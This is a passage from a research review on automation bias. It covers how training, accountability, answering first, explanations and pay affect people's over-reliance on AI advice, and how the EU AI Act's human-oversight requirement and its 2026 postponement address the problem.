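Seeing an aid fail might work better than being warned that it can. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people operate a simulated industrial process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some people saw the aid miss faults, while others were only told that it might fail. Those who saw the misses became less complacent about the alarms and made fewer omission errors. But they were just as complacent about the aid's diagnoses and made no fewer commission errors.

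Skitka's training had the opposite result, reducing commission errors but not omission errors. Training may therefore protect people only against some failures, perhaps mainly the ones they have experienced. But Bahner and colleagues had only 24 participants, so they could easily have missed a modest effect on commission errors.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that experiencing an aid's failures affected people more strongly than experiencing its successes. This is a reason to include failures in training, but also to keep them from being much more common there than at work, or people may stop using a good aid. Vicente and Matute kept the mislabelled samples out of the first ten trials so that people would not form a bad first impression of the AI. The reverse would be worth testing, by showing people at the start an example of the AI mislabelling a sample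 and telling them the right answer.

Both training studies found that training gives partial protection against automation bias. It doesn't make people immune, though. Flawed advice still misled the physicians in the Pakistani trial after they had completed 20 hours of AI training. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* states that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", which is too pessimistic if "prevented" includes partial protection.

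Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that holding people accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions also reduced automation bias. An earlier study found that pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more, but this is weaker evidence because conscientious pilots might both feel more accountable and check more.

All these studies measured errors while people still had the aid, so they don't show whether training or accountability prevents people from repeating the aid's errors once they no longer have it.

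### Answering first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, which are ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice. They showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but a quarter of the time it failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one.

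Some of the 199 participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw them. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice immediately followed it 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for people who had to answer, wait or click. Results for these three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting.

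The forcing designs also left much of the harm in place:

| Chose the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Answer, wait or click first |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| On all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions. If the forcing designs had only helped people reject bad advice, overall scores should have been about 5 points higher than with immediate advice, but they were only 1 point higher. This implies that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient slightly less often with the forcing designs (about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 72 with immediate advice), presumably because they sometimes ignored good advice.

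Buçinca and colleagues did not test people again without the AI. In theory, answering first should protect skill, because people practise the task every time, but it is less likely to stop them from inheriting the AI's bias. Glickman and Sharot's participants judged each group of faces before seeing the AI's answer, and their first answers still became more biased. Practising alone before using the AI did not protect people in the tissue-sample experiments either.

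### Explanations and pay

An explanation can help people check an AI's answer, as it did on the harder mazes in the experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, but it can also just make the answer more convincing. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, right or wrong. People working with the AI were no more accurate when they saw explanations than when they saw only its answer and confidence. Vicente and Matute cite a review of many such experiments that found no significant overall effect of explanations on how well people and AI performed together.

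Other changes to the display have had similar results. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people did logical reasoning and estimation tasks with a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, or advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each measure reduced overreliance in some versions of the task, but people generally got no better at deciding when to rely on the AI. In some conditions, they became more confident after deciding badly.

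*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with more detailed displays of an AI's advice. The displays changed how often people followed the AI but not how well they told its good advice from its bad, so they did not reduce what Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss. The AI was right 75 per cent of the time. Across all the displays, people overruled 39 per cent of its wrong advice and 28 per cent of its correct advice. They therefore chose correctly between following and overruling it in about 64 per cent of cases, compared with 75 per cent if they had always followed it.

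Paying people for correct answers reduced overreliance in the maze experiments. It also reduced reliance in the experiments on saying "I don't know", though most of the effect remained. As with explanations, the researchers measured reliance only while people had the AI.

In the Turkish school experiment, having the chatbot give hints instead of answers prevented the harm to learning, even after students no longer had the chatbot. But the experiment did not test whether students repeated a chatbot's mistakes.

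### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. A company must supply such a system in a way that lets the people overseeing it "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the article calls automation bias (European Commission, *Article 14*). Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this is the only psychological bias the Act names.

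Article 14 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to AI in areas such as education, asylum and criminal justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A colonoscopy aid that private clinics already use may therefore never have to comply.

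The July law also weakened the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Companies must now help their staff learn about AI, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### Is awareness enough?

Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiments with Chen, argues that human oversight is generally a poor safeguard. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policy documents and found that they relied on people to correct algorithms, which people are mostly unable to do. Automation bias persists even when people are trained and clearly told to check the system's output. Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

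According to Green, a rule that doesn't work can be worse than no rule, because it gives governments a false sense of security about using a faulty algorithm. It also shifts the blame for mistakes from the agency that bought the algorithm to the employee who failed to overrule it. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that their oversight works, before the public decides whether to approve the algorithm.

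The warning experiments partly support this criticism. A company doing the minimum under Article 14 might provide something like a general notice that AI can be wrong. Such a notice nearly halved the errors people made with the AI in Experiment 2 but hardly reduced them in Experiment 3, which repeated the test.

Laux and Ruschemeier agree that a notice alone would be too weak, and see a considerable risk that companies will provide nothing more. But Article 14 also says that people must be able to oversee a system "effectively", so they argue that courts should read it as requiring measures that actually reduce automation bias. Some of these measures are up to the organisation using the AI, which controls its employees' workload and training. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards for the Act to refer to current research on automation bias. There is still time for this, because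 work on the standards is continuing despite the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

This reply is convincing only if someone tests whether the oversight works. Green's own review mentions a child-welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, so failure is not inevitable. Laux and Ruschemeier note that automation bias would be hard to prove from one bad decision, because anyone can make a mistake. An organisation could instead mix cases with known answers into its employees' normal work and make the AI wrong on some of them. It should count both the wrong outputs that employees catch and the correct ones they overrule. This would be harder for decisions such as whether a shortlist is fair, where people may disagree about the right answer.

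Even a good test of this kind could miss bias inheritance. Article 14 is about people who rely too much on an AI's output. But an overseer who has picked up the AI's error may examine every case carefully and still agree with the AI, because both apply the same wrong rule. To detect this, the organisation would also have to give employees some cases without the AI's output, and compare their mistakes with the AI's and with those of colleagues who have never used it.
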